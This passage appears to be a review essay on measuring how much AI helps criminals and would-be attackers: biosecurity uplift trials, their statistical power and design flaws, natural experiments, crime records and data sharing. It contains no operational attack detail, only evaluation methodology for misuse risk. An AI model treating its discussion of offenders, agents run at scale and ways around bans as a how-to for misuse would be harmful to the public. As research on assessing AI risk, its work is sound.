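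The study also shows that the quality of a model's instructions is a poor predictor of uplift. Experts judged the instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Even excellent instruction can add little if people could have found it elsewhere.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would work. Active Site's trial gives some reason to be cautious about such predictions, because forecasters expected about twice as many people to succeed without AI as actually did.

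### What is known about 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and cope better with badly written questions. They think future trials could find greater uplift. Their expectation is reasonable, but it rests on the quality of written advice, and good written results also led forecasters to expect too much in 2025.

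Researchers have made written tests more like laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice usually can't. The scores may somewhat understate the agents' ability, because the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided and another choice might also have worked.

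Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBench-Protocol* from 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59%. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test that uses raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity that researchers face. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 also includes a simulated laboratory workflow.

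These tests are harder to pass by recalling facts, but none measures whether a person does better with AI than without it. Working scientists' experience suggests that the gap has not closed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

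### Can people tell whether AI helped?

Asking participants whether AI helps would be much cheaper than running an eight-week trial, but their answers can be misleading. Between weeks two and eight of Active Site's trial, participants with AI came to rate it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

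Hong and colleagues think the AI users had discovered the models' practical limits, since the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The timing of the tasks may also have contributed. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA task, so users' opinions could have fallen as they spent more time on that task, while the control group never saw those mistakes. Neither group could see how it would have done in the other condition, so the AI users' disappointment is compatible with the modest benefit that the trial estimated.

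Zhang and colleagues found a different error among their novices, who were overconfident with or without AI. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI made participants more confident and more accurate.

Software developers have even misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and it decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

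METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These results do not show that the original finding was wrong, because both the tools and the developers' experience with them had changed.

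A new problem in the later trial was that 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, since developers were likely to withhold the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

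## What do uplift trials fail to capture?

Others who run uplift trials have had problems like METR's. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what goes wrong in such studies, and grouped the answers into nine problems. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and seven looked at possible misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the list may miss problems in companies' own tests. The interviews do not measure how much each problem shifts a result, but one can often work out the direction.

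### Tasks, comparisons and volunteers

Researchers running a trial have to choose a task, and usually one way of doing it. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on the others. If AI helps most on a route that nobody tested, the trial understates uplift. It overstates uplift when the task leaves out a stage where AI is little help. Active Site's volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks as separate exercises, so Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that the volunteers could have set up a laboratory or completed the whole project on their own.

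The choice of control group can also make a trial's estimate too high or too low. If the control group has worse tools than real offenders have, the trial overstates uplift. If those tools include AI, the trial understates AI's total effect. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use the "Web" tab on Google, because ordinary search results may come with an AI summary. As more everyday software includes AI, a control group without AI will resemble fewer real people.

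Researchers also can't recruit the people they most want to study, so they use students or professionals instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the choice of which offender to imitate "especially consequential". Half of Active Site's volunteers came from biological fields. The students in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) were more educated and experienced than the company had expected. People who know some biology may need less help from a chatbot than beginners do, or may gain more from it because they can follow its answers. A trial would have to include both groups to find out.

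A trial that loses the keenest AI users will probably understate uplift. Some people refuse to join if they might have to work without AI, and METR (2026) made this worse by cutting its pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer who did join completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

People also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A trial of people new to AI would therefore understate what they could soon do. Hong and colleagues gave all their volunteers four hours of general training before forming the groups, yet volunteers in the AI group still used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. If most of the skilled AI users land in one group by chance, the trial can overstate or understate uplift. Researchers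 can prevent this imbalance by measuring AI skill first and balancing the groups.

### Changing models, cheating and expectations

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can change partway through a study, and the company can make the change without telling anyone. While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had stayed the same. A study that continued after such a change would understate what the earlier version could do. New models can also become available midway. Active Site's volunteers got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is an average over several models and is weak evidence about the last two.

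Members of the control group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, a gain of 13.4 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group uses AI as effectively as the AI group, the control group's rate rises to about 10% and the measured gain falls to 10 points. The measured gain also shrinks if AI users pass on what they have learned to the control group. Active Site blocked AI on the laptops it supplied, put the groups in separate rooms, and at the end asked participants whether they had cheated. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

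Some interviewees suggested letting people admit to cheating after the study without penalty. Incentives are harder to get right. Paying volunteers for success makes them more like criminals, who profit only if they succeed, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate to most of the people who answered their written questions, which removed that reason to cheat but also some of the motive to try hard.

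Trials can't use a placebo for a chatbot, so participants know which group they are in. People with AI may persist because they expect it to help, and people without it may become discouraged. Both reactions make the model's answers look more useful than they are. But a criminal with a chatbot also knows he has one, and any confidence it gives him is part of its real effect. The early gains that Aguirre and colleagues saw among novices may have come partly from motivation. Counting that motivation as uplift would be an error in a study of the model's advice, but not in a forecast of how many people will attempt an attack.

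### Missing details and misread results

Poor documentation distorts the published record more than any single trial. Because of commercial or security concerns, the interviewees did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published. The published evidence will understate uplift if researchers withhold results because they are alarming, and overstate it if they leave dull results unpublished. Published reports also often omit basic details. One interviewee asked of trials in AI companies' reports, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

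*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. Its checklist covers the threat, how the test was built, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison with humans and the interpretation of the results. For example, a report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and how long the company had to interpret the results before release. Companies can give sensitive details to an independent body, which then vouches for those details.

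However, STREAM was written for benchmarks, which test a model alone, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix. It also grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test could still get a perfect score if it was reported well. The *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does include uplift studies among the biological evaluations it discusses.

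The ninth problem is interpreting the results. An interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they could use the same model after a few years of practice. Companies deciding whether to release a model need to know the second, but trials measure the first, which is usually lower. Murray and colleagues point out that trials also cannot measure models that do not exist yet. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new people.

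### What could the laboratory trial have detected?

Even a trial without any of these problems can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group completed the tasks.

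To find out what the trial could still detect, let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an improvement and gives a false alarm one time in 20 if AI does nothing. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. Now set p₀ at 0.066 and try 0.20 for p₁:

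- The first term is 2.487², or 6.18.
- The term in square brackets is 0.062 + 0.160 = 0.222.
- The difference between the rates is 0.134, and its square is 0.0180.
- The answer is 6.18 × 0.222 / 0.0180, or about 76 people.

The groups were about that size, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly tripled the success rate. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2%, would have taken about 250 people in each group. Hong and colleagues' own calculation was similar, giving a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to between 17% and 18%.

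A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI had no effect. Five people succeeded without AI. On the exact test that the researchers used, the difference would have been significant if 13 people had succeeded with AI, but not if 12 had, even though 12 is more than twice five.

Only four people in the AI group succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI doubling the success rate, but it is strong evidence against a fivefold increase on these tasks with these models.

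### What volunteers do not do

The nine problems could just as easily affect a trial of AI in office work. Trials about crime have further gaps, because researchers can't let volunteers commit crimes. A trial usually measures only one of the four factors that determine harm, the success rate per attempt, and often only for part of the crime.

| What most trials leave out | Effect on estimated uplift | Reason |
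|---|---|---|
| Taking and laundering money | Overstates | A later bottleneck can cancel an early gain |
| Criminal contacts | Overstates | Offenders without AI can buy kits or ask accomplices |
| Fear of arrest | Overstates | Volunteers can safely ask a monitored chatbot anything |
| Defenders who use AI | Overstates | Some attacks that work in a trial would fail |
| Displacement | Overstates | AI-assisted crimes may replace others |
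| Repetition at scale | Understates | Offenders can repeat cheap attempts thousands of times |
| New offenders | Understates | Volunteers do not choose whether to start |
| Months of practice | Usually understates | Offenders can go on learning to use AI |
| Criminal motive | Either | Determined people get more from AI, but also from other tools |
| Working in a group | Either | Colleagues can build on AI's advice, or may already know it |

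A time limit can make a trial overstate or understate AI's uplift, depending on the task. In Active Site's trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The control group might have caught up given a few more months, so the trial may overstate the lasting difference. Almost everyone ran out of time on the harder tasks, where a longer trial might have revealed a gain.

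It is also hard to predict what groups could do from trials of individuals. Active Site's volunteers worked alone, as did OpenAI's in 2024. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone offenders mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical ability. An organised group can assign the practical work to someone who has done it before, so the same information may help it more. Romero-Severson and colleagues also call for research on what AI adds to groups. Insiders differ from both because they can bypass checks that would stop an outsider, with or without a chatbot.

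Trials probably miss the most when AI brings in new offenders. Researchers assign everyone in a trial to attempt the task, so they can't see who would have chosen to attempt it. Suppose AI leaves the success rate of a fraud unchanged but makes it so easy to try that twice as many people do. A trial would correctly show no effect on the success rate, even though the number of victims doubled.

The largest unknown that could offset attackers' gains is how much AI helps defenders. Sperisen and colleagues note that hacking challenges with no active defender leave out this help. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended. Defending agents fixed weaknesses 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to stop every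 intrusion.

The researchers found no significant difference between either of these rates and the attackers' 28.3%. The percentages are consistent with 46 attempts on each side, which would mean 13 successes for the attackers and 7 for the defenders under the hardest rule. With so few attempts, the contests could easily have missed a real advantage for attackers. But they do show that the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence.

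### The few who matter most

An average is a reasonable measure for mass-market fraud, but it can be badly misleading for a rare and very harmful attack. If AI helps even one malicious expert create a deadly pathogen, small gains among everyone else hardly matter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, raised this objection to OpenAI's 2024 trial.

A small average gain can also greatly increase the number of people who can carry out an attack. Suppose skill at some attack follows a bell curve, and only people at least three standard deviations above the average can carry it out, or about 135 in 100,000. If AI improves everyone by 0.3 standard deviations, that number rises to about 347, more than two and a half times as many. A trial with 77 people in each group would have a 59% chance of detecting the shift in average scores, and probably nobody in either group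 would complete the attack.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much AI helps a determined user beyond the documents, search engines and software already available. Researchers could recruit people with the relevant skills and motivation, or report results separately for each kind of offender, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends. A state laboratory may gain proportionally less than a beginner, but a modest gain could matter more there because the laboratory already has specialists and equipment.

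Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. Researchers who search a small trial for the subgroup with the biggest gain are likely to pick one that did well by chance.

### When an agent does the work

All these trials measure how much AI improves a person's performance. That measure is useful if the person does most of the work, but misleading if an AI agent can do the job alone. In both RAND's hacking research and Zhang and colleagues' study, AI working alone often did better than people using it, so those people's results understate what an offender could achieve by leaving the work to AI.

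Counting how many people succeed also leaves out how many attempts each person can make. Suppose a skilled person succeeds in 5% of attempts and an agent in only 2%, but the agent makes 200 attempts in the time the person makes one. In that time, the agent will average four successes and the person 0.05. Yet the agent would appear worse in a trial that allowed one attempt each. In a related problem, METR could not reliably measure how long software developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

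Trials that give people AI assistance are still useful for crimes in which someone has to handle materials, meet an accomplice or collect money. For crimes committed entirely on computers, researchers also need to test the AI agent alone, and to count attempts and costs as well as people.

### How strict should the standard of proof be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 common guidelines for such trials, based on five principles. A study should measure the ability it is meant to measure, establish that AI caused the difference, state whom the result applies to, have enough data for its statistical claims, and disclose enough for others to check and repeat the work. Several of the guidelines address problems that the interviewees raised. For example, researchers should test participants' AI skill before assigning them to groups, track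 who actually uses AI, and give the control group the same screen with the AI features disabled.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. In that form, Active Site's main finding would be that, among 153 novices over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 chatbots multiplied the completion rate for three laboratory tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone. Stated this way, the finding is hard to mistake for proof that AI is harmless. As stated in the proposal, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

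The guidelines' most debatable rule is that new claims that AI caused something need a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI had no effect. The stricter threshold is meant to reduce early false positives, which could mislead a young field whose findings affect important decisions. Looser thresholds may apply to direct replications and to very large studies registered in advance, with over 1,000 people in each group. Under the guidelines, researchers should also treat p-values as degrees of evidence and report the size of the effect.

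A stricter threshold makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20% would fall from 80% to about 47%. Restoring that chance to 80% would take about 144 people in each group. For studies that measure average scores, the guidelines suggest planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the stricter threshold, detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 260 people in each group, but the median study in the interviews had 110 in total.

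Suppose companies ran trials of Active Site's size on 1,000 models, 300 of which really tripled the success rate while the others had no effect:

| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.005 | 159 | 3 or 4 |

The stricter threshold prevents about 32 false alarms but misses another 99 dangerous models. It is better only if a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a missed danger. If only 50 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, it would prevent about 43 false alarms and miss another 17 dangerous models. The looser threshold would then be better only if a miss were at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, a miss could easily be far worse than that.

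OpenAI faced this choice in 2024. In its trial, experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than experts without it. Because the company compared many outcomes, it used a stricter significance threshold for each one, and none of the differences met it. It noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected mainly to the stricter threshold. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

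The correction guards against false positives, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will eventually find a "significant" one by chance. But researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main outcome before the trial begins, as the 2026 guidelines require. The threshold of 0.005 is reasonable for a scientific claim that AI has raised novices' abilities, but it is too strict for deciding whether to keep a temporary safeguard while a second trial runs, since the safeguard may be only a small burden and can be removed later.

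The guidelines also mention equivalence testing, which would require a company to show that any gain is below an agreed limit before it calls a model safe. Someone has to set that limit first, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company had committed to act on "material uplift" without defining it. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, Active Site's trial would not have shown that the gain was below it, because the trial's interval extends to a 2.62-fold increase. Even if AI made no difference, a trial with a 6.6% success rate would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

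## How can real uplift be measured?

Even a trial large enough to rule out a doubling would only measure how volunteers perform on a set task. Crime records cover real offenders and victims, but nobody randomly assigned AI to those offenders. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, so that one method covers what another misses. The studies can support each other only if they measure the same thing.

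### Deciding what to measure

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For AI uplift, it has five parts: whose capability, which AI system, compared with what, on which outcome, and over what period. The question "Does AI help scammers?" specifies none of them. A researcher could instead ask how much more money romance-scam groups of 10 to 50 people would take each month if they could use the chatbots on general sale in January 2027. The study would cover the following year and compare them with the same groups using the translation software, templates and staff they would otherwise have had.

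Changing one part of a study, such as the baseline, can change how much uplift it finds. One of Paskov's interviewees warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline moves with every release, so a large total change never shows up. Researchers can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline without AI.

Gupta and colleagues settled most of these choices before their study of attack plans began. To work on a chemical plan, for example, a participant had to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but not a degree in it. The results therefore apply to people with a little training, not to complete beginners or chemists. The researchers also measured the effects on new and revised plans separately, because a model could help with one and not the other.

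### A before-and-after study of ChatGPT

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) looks for AI's effect in records of real abuse. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event, extends it, and compares it with what happened next:

weekly reports = a + b × week + c × (0 before the event, 1 after) + d × weeks since the event

Here c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the weekly trend. The study used ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the event and found that weekly reports of malicious IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) jumped by 1.12 million, and weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams by 722. These jumps put reports about 24% and 76% above the levels expected from the earlier trends.

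According to the study's own equation, most of the jump in IP reports disappeared within 48 weeks. The paper calls its estimate of d, −16,670, trivial compared with the jump, but the equation subtracts that amount again every week. By the end of the data, the subtractions total about 800,000, or 71% of the jump. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.079), so the decline may be due to chance, but these data only weakly support a lasting rise.

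Timing is also a problem because the IP data, which run from January 2022 to October 2023, contain only one December, straight after ChatGPT's release. Any seasonal rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, note that DDoS-for-hire attacks, which flood a website or connection with traffic, increase over the Christmas holidays. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after the release, police in several countries began seizing the sites that sell these attacks. The seizures cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, so they can't explain a jump. But an equation with a single break at ChatGPT's release will mix in the effect of anything else that happened around then.

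Both series also depend on who was reporting. AbuseIPDB, the source of the IP data, accepts automatic reports from its users' servers, so the count rises when more administrators connect their servers, even if attackers do nothing new. The scam reports came from Chainabuse, a site that opened in May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022). Yet the study's series starts in January 2021, and its equation implies about 49,000 reports before the site opened.

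Those early reports probably came from another site. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired Bitcoinabuse.com and combined that site's past reports with Chainabuse's. If the study's series joins the two sites, new users arriving at Chainabuse in its first months could produce a jump in reports without any increase in scams. The study also describes 281,115 scam reports, but its published equation implies a total of about 163,000. A standard regression would reproduce the full total, so the analysis may have left out some of the data.

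Offenders seem to have taken up ChatGPT slowly, so a gradual rise in scam reports would fit better than an immediate jump. The study checked whether Bitcoin's price could explain the reports and still found a jump of 700 a week, but with a 95% confidence interval from 58 to 1,342. It had no comparison series and advises caution about causality. The evidence supports the claim that reports rose around that time, but not that ChatGPT caused the rise. An easy further test would be to apply the same method only to data from before the release, as if ChatGPT had come out in, say, June 2022. If that also produced a jump, the November jump would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

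### Comparing an exposed crime with an unexposed one

A comparison series can remove influences that affect both crimes. Take a crime that AI could plausibly help with, which rises from 100 cases a month to 150 after a new model comes out. Over the same period, a similar crime with no obvious use for AI rises from 100 to 130. The first crime has grown by 50%, but without AI it would presumably have grown by 30%, like the second. The method, called difference-in-differences, gives:

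AI's effect = (150 / 100) / (130 / 100) − 1 = 1.5 / 1.3 − 1 ≈ 15%

AI therefore accounts for 20 of the 150 cases. When the two crimes differ in size, dividing their growth factors is safer than subtracting their increases. If the unexposed crime had risen from 1,000 to 1,300, subtraction would imply that AI had prevented 250 crimes, while division would still give a 15% increase due to AI.

With numbers this small, chance alone could produce the result. If cases occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 66% rise. With a hundred times as many cases, it narrows to between 11% and 20%. More data do nothing, however, to correct a bad comparison:

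| What really happened | Exposed crime without AI | AI's real effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| The two crimes would have grown equally | 130 | +15% |
| Something else also pushed up the exposed crime | 145 | +3% |
| AI caused 10 of the extra cases of the "unexposed" crime | 120 | +25% |
| AI led offenders to switch 10 cases from one crime to the other | 140 | +7%, with no change in the two crimes combined |

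The method depends on parallel trends, meaning that the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but even trends that were parallel for a long time may diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) describes how scam texts that try to get the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots became widely available but phishing kits were also becoming easier to get. If researchers compared these texts with a crime that does not use such kits, they would attribute the kits' effect to AI.

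AI may also affect the comparison crime. Linguists have faced a similar problem. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tested whether people had begun to use ChatGPT's favourite words more often in speech. It compared those words with others that had similar histories, but excluded close synonyms and any words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely. Crime researchers could likewise exclude crimes that offenders might easily switch to or from, and any in which AI is useful, but this may leave few types of fraud. It may be more practical to compare crimes with different degrees of exposure to AI. For example, if translation is a real source of uplift, fraud against Finnish speakers should have grown faster than fraud against English speakers, because far more offenders already knew English.

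This kind of comparison has worked for cybercrime before. Vu and colleagues describe a British police campaign that used Google adverts in 2017 and 2018 to warn people searching for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. To study the 2022 seizures, the researchers combined three independent collections of attack records with web traffic, the sites' own statistics and users' conversations. A single error is unlikely to distort all of these sources in the same way, and the attack records consistently showed that attacks fell only briefly.

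### When something else decides who has AI

Offenders who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so uplift is best measured when a company's schedule, a court or a technical fault decides who has access. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia got it.

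Access to the tool made the median petition 49% longer, and independent raters judged the writing better and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise). Slightly over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated, so the effect on people who used the tool could be nearly twice as large, but a rise of more than about 3 points is still unlikely.

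Like a petition, a scam message has to persuade a stranger to act, and someone who measured only the quality of the petitions would have found uplift. The petitions also became more alike, which would hurt scammers because filters check for repetition. But the same design would be hard to use for studying fraud. Change.org could compare countries because it knew where its writers were. A scam group in Myanmar may use an American chatbot to write to victims in Australia, so researchers would need to know where the offender was, and victims usually can't tell them.

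People can also get around bans. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers there became 8.7% less productive in the first week. But Italians also began searching for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell only briefly because people got around the block. If a third of the affected developers had kept their access and worked as usual, the others would have become about 13% less productive. Many cybercriminals already hide their location, so a national ban would reveal little about how much AI helps them.

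A chatbot outage cuts off users everywhere. Telecoms companies could check whether scam texts are rarer while a popular chatbot is down than during the same hours in other weeks. But a scammer may wait a few hours for the chatbot to come back, even if he could have managed without it. Outages therefore measure how much offenders rely on AI in the short term, which may be very different from uplift.

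Account bans last longer. If an AI company bans accounts above a certain risk score, it could compare scam groups just above the threshold with groups just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Some banned groups would open new accounts or switch to another company's model, so the comparison would tend to understate AI's effect. Companies could also create better natural experiments with little extra effort. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway and could plan the order with researchers.

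### Better data, and who holds it

An AI company that bans a scam group rarely knows how much money the group was making. The bank that handled the payments does not know whether the group used AI. Much of the necessary information already exists, but different organisations hold the pieces:

| Information | Main holders | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' accounts | Pollsters, complaint centres | Questions and labels about AI | Checks against case files |
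| Case files | Police, prosecutors | Seized phones, computers and messages | A record of what AI did at each stage |
| Criminal prices and jobs | University archives, security companies | Advertisements and forum posts | Prices actually paid, and closed groups |
| Chatbot use | AI companies | Conversations and model versions | Random samples, and what the offender earned |
| Payments | Banks, cryptocurrency tracing companies | Amounts and timing | A link to AI use |
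| Calls and texts | Telecoms companies | Volumes, including failed attempts | A link to AI use and losses |

Checking surveys against case files could greatly change estimates of how often scammers use AI. In Gallup's survey, respondents said AI was involved in 12% of scam cases. Police could compare victims' answers with the scammers' seized computers. If they found that victims noticed 20% of the scams that used AI and wrongly suspected AI in 3% of the others, the correction used earlier for faulty detectors would put the true share at (12 − 3) / (20 − 3), or 53%. If victims instead wrongly suspected AI in 10% of the others, the true share would be 20%. Scammers whose computers police have seized may not be typical, so this check would be rough, but it would still improve on having none.

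Police forces could also replace the yes-or-no AI label with a short form. For each stage of the crime, an investigator would record whether the offender used AI, what the AI did, what the evidence was, and what else the offender could have used. The form needs an "unknown" option so that investigators don't have to guess. Two people should code some of the same files independently to see how often they agree. Forces could use the form on a random sample of cases instead of all of them. A sample of 500 would estimate a 20% share to within about 3.5 percentage points.

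Investigators rarely obtain the messages from every case, but researchers can estimate how much AI text a large collection contains without classifying each message. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) did this for consumer complaints and press releases, after testing the method on AI text and pre-ChatGPT human text mixed in known proportions. Telecoms companies could apply the method to the scam texts that customers report to them. This would measure only how widely scammers use AI, not whether it makes them more capable.

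Researchers could look in criminal markets for gains that nobody discusses. If chatbots do the work of hired translators, scam groups should advertise for fewer translators and pay them less. Researchers would need to track volumes as well as prices, because a price may fall either when a service becomes cheaper to supply or when fewer people want it. They could track both in the forum archive that Hughes and colleagues used, although an advertised price doesn't prove that a sale took place. Counting conversations about AI is not enough. In Sundriyal and colleagues' darknet data, 92.5% of AI-related posts and comments came after ChatGPT's release, in 38% of the period studied. Such posts and comments were therefore about 20 times as frequent as before, but that increase doesn't measure how much more the members stole.

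AI companies mostly publish cases they choose themselves, and Hughes and colleagues note that the data behind such reports is generally not public. Companies could instead randomly sample banned accounts every three months and have outsiders classify them using the same rules each time. They could also let testers run accounts that imitate offenders, which would show how much of a rise in detected misuse came from better detection.

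To connect AI use with losses, a neutral body would have to match records from AI companies, banks and telecoms firms. The companies could replace phone numbers and payment addresses with codes before handing over the records, and the body would publish only totals for large sets of records. The codes would need a secret key, because there are few enough phone numbers that someone could otherwise encode them all and look up the matches. The totals would show whether criminal groups that used AI contacted more people or took more money from each person. Larger criminal groups may be more likely to use AI, which could also explain a difference, so the matched data would be most useful when combined with bans or staged releases.

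### Better trials

A new trial should compare at least three arms: people working alone with the best ordinary tools, people who also have AI, and an AI agent working alone. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 30% succeed with it, and 25% of the agent's runs succeed. AI then adds 20 percentage points to a person's success rate, but the person adds only 5 points to the agent's, so an offender might do better to start many agents and leave them to work. Yu and colleagues came close to this design with their penetration testers, but ran the agent only once, although agents are cheap enough to run hundreds of times.

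Paskov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study, and give researchers secure access to it if the company does not want to keep selling it. Keeping old versions would also let researchers give this year's model to half of the AI users in next year's trial, and so tell whether a larger gain comes from the new model or from people's greater experience with AI. Each new generation of models needs a new trial, with some tasks kept secret so that the answers do not end up in the models' training data. Between trials, researchers could run the agent alone every month, and recruit participants early if its results suddenly improve.

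Studies should measure outcomes across the whole crime script. In the laboratory trial at Los Alamos, most failures came on the second of three days. Among the people who reached that day, one of the four without AI passed it, compared with three of the five with AI. Only one person without AI reached the third day, so the trial provided almost no evidence about AI's effect on that stage. Romero-Severson and colleagues now recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one.

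They also argue that such studies should aim to explain how AI helps and give up on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Closely observing ten people can reveal where a chatbot's advice goes wrong. But a government deciding how strict a safeguard should be also needs to know how large the effect is, which requires studying more people.

Researchers studying fraud could measure something closer to real losses than clicks on a link. They could give each volunteer $50 in a study account and see how much the volunteer hands over during several weeks of contact with a person working alone, a person using AI or an AI agent. The volunteers would get the money back afterwards. People who know they have joined a study may be more careful than usual, or more careless with money they did not earn.

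Researchers can then check trials against crime records. If a trial found that AI makes an attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and AI was used in half of all successful frauds in case files, the attributable share would be 17%. In the comparison of two crimes above, it was 20 cases out of 150, or 13%. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, such close agreement would be much stronger evidence than either result alone. If the crime records showed no effect, researchers would have reason to look for a bottleneck the trial left out.

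### Acting before the evidence is complete

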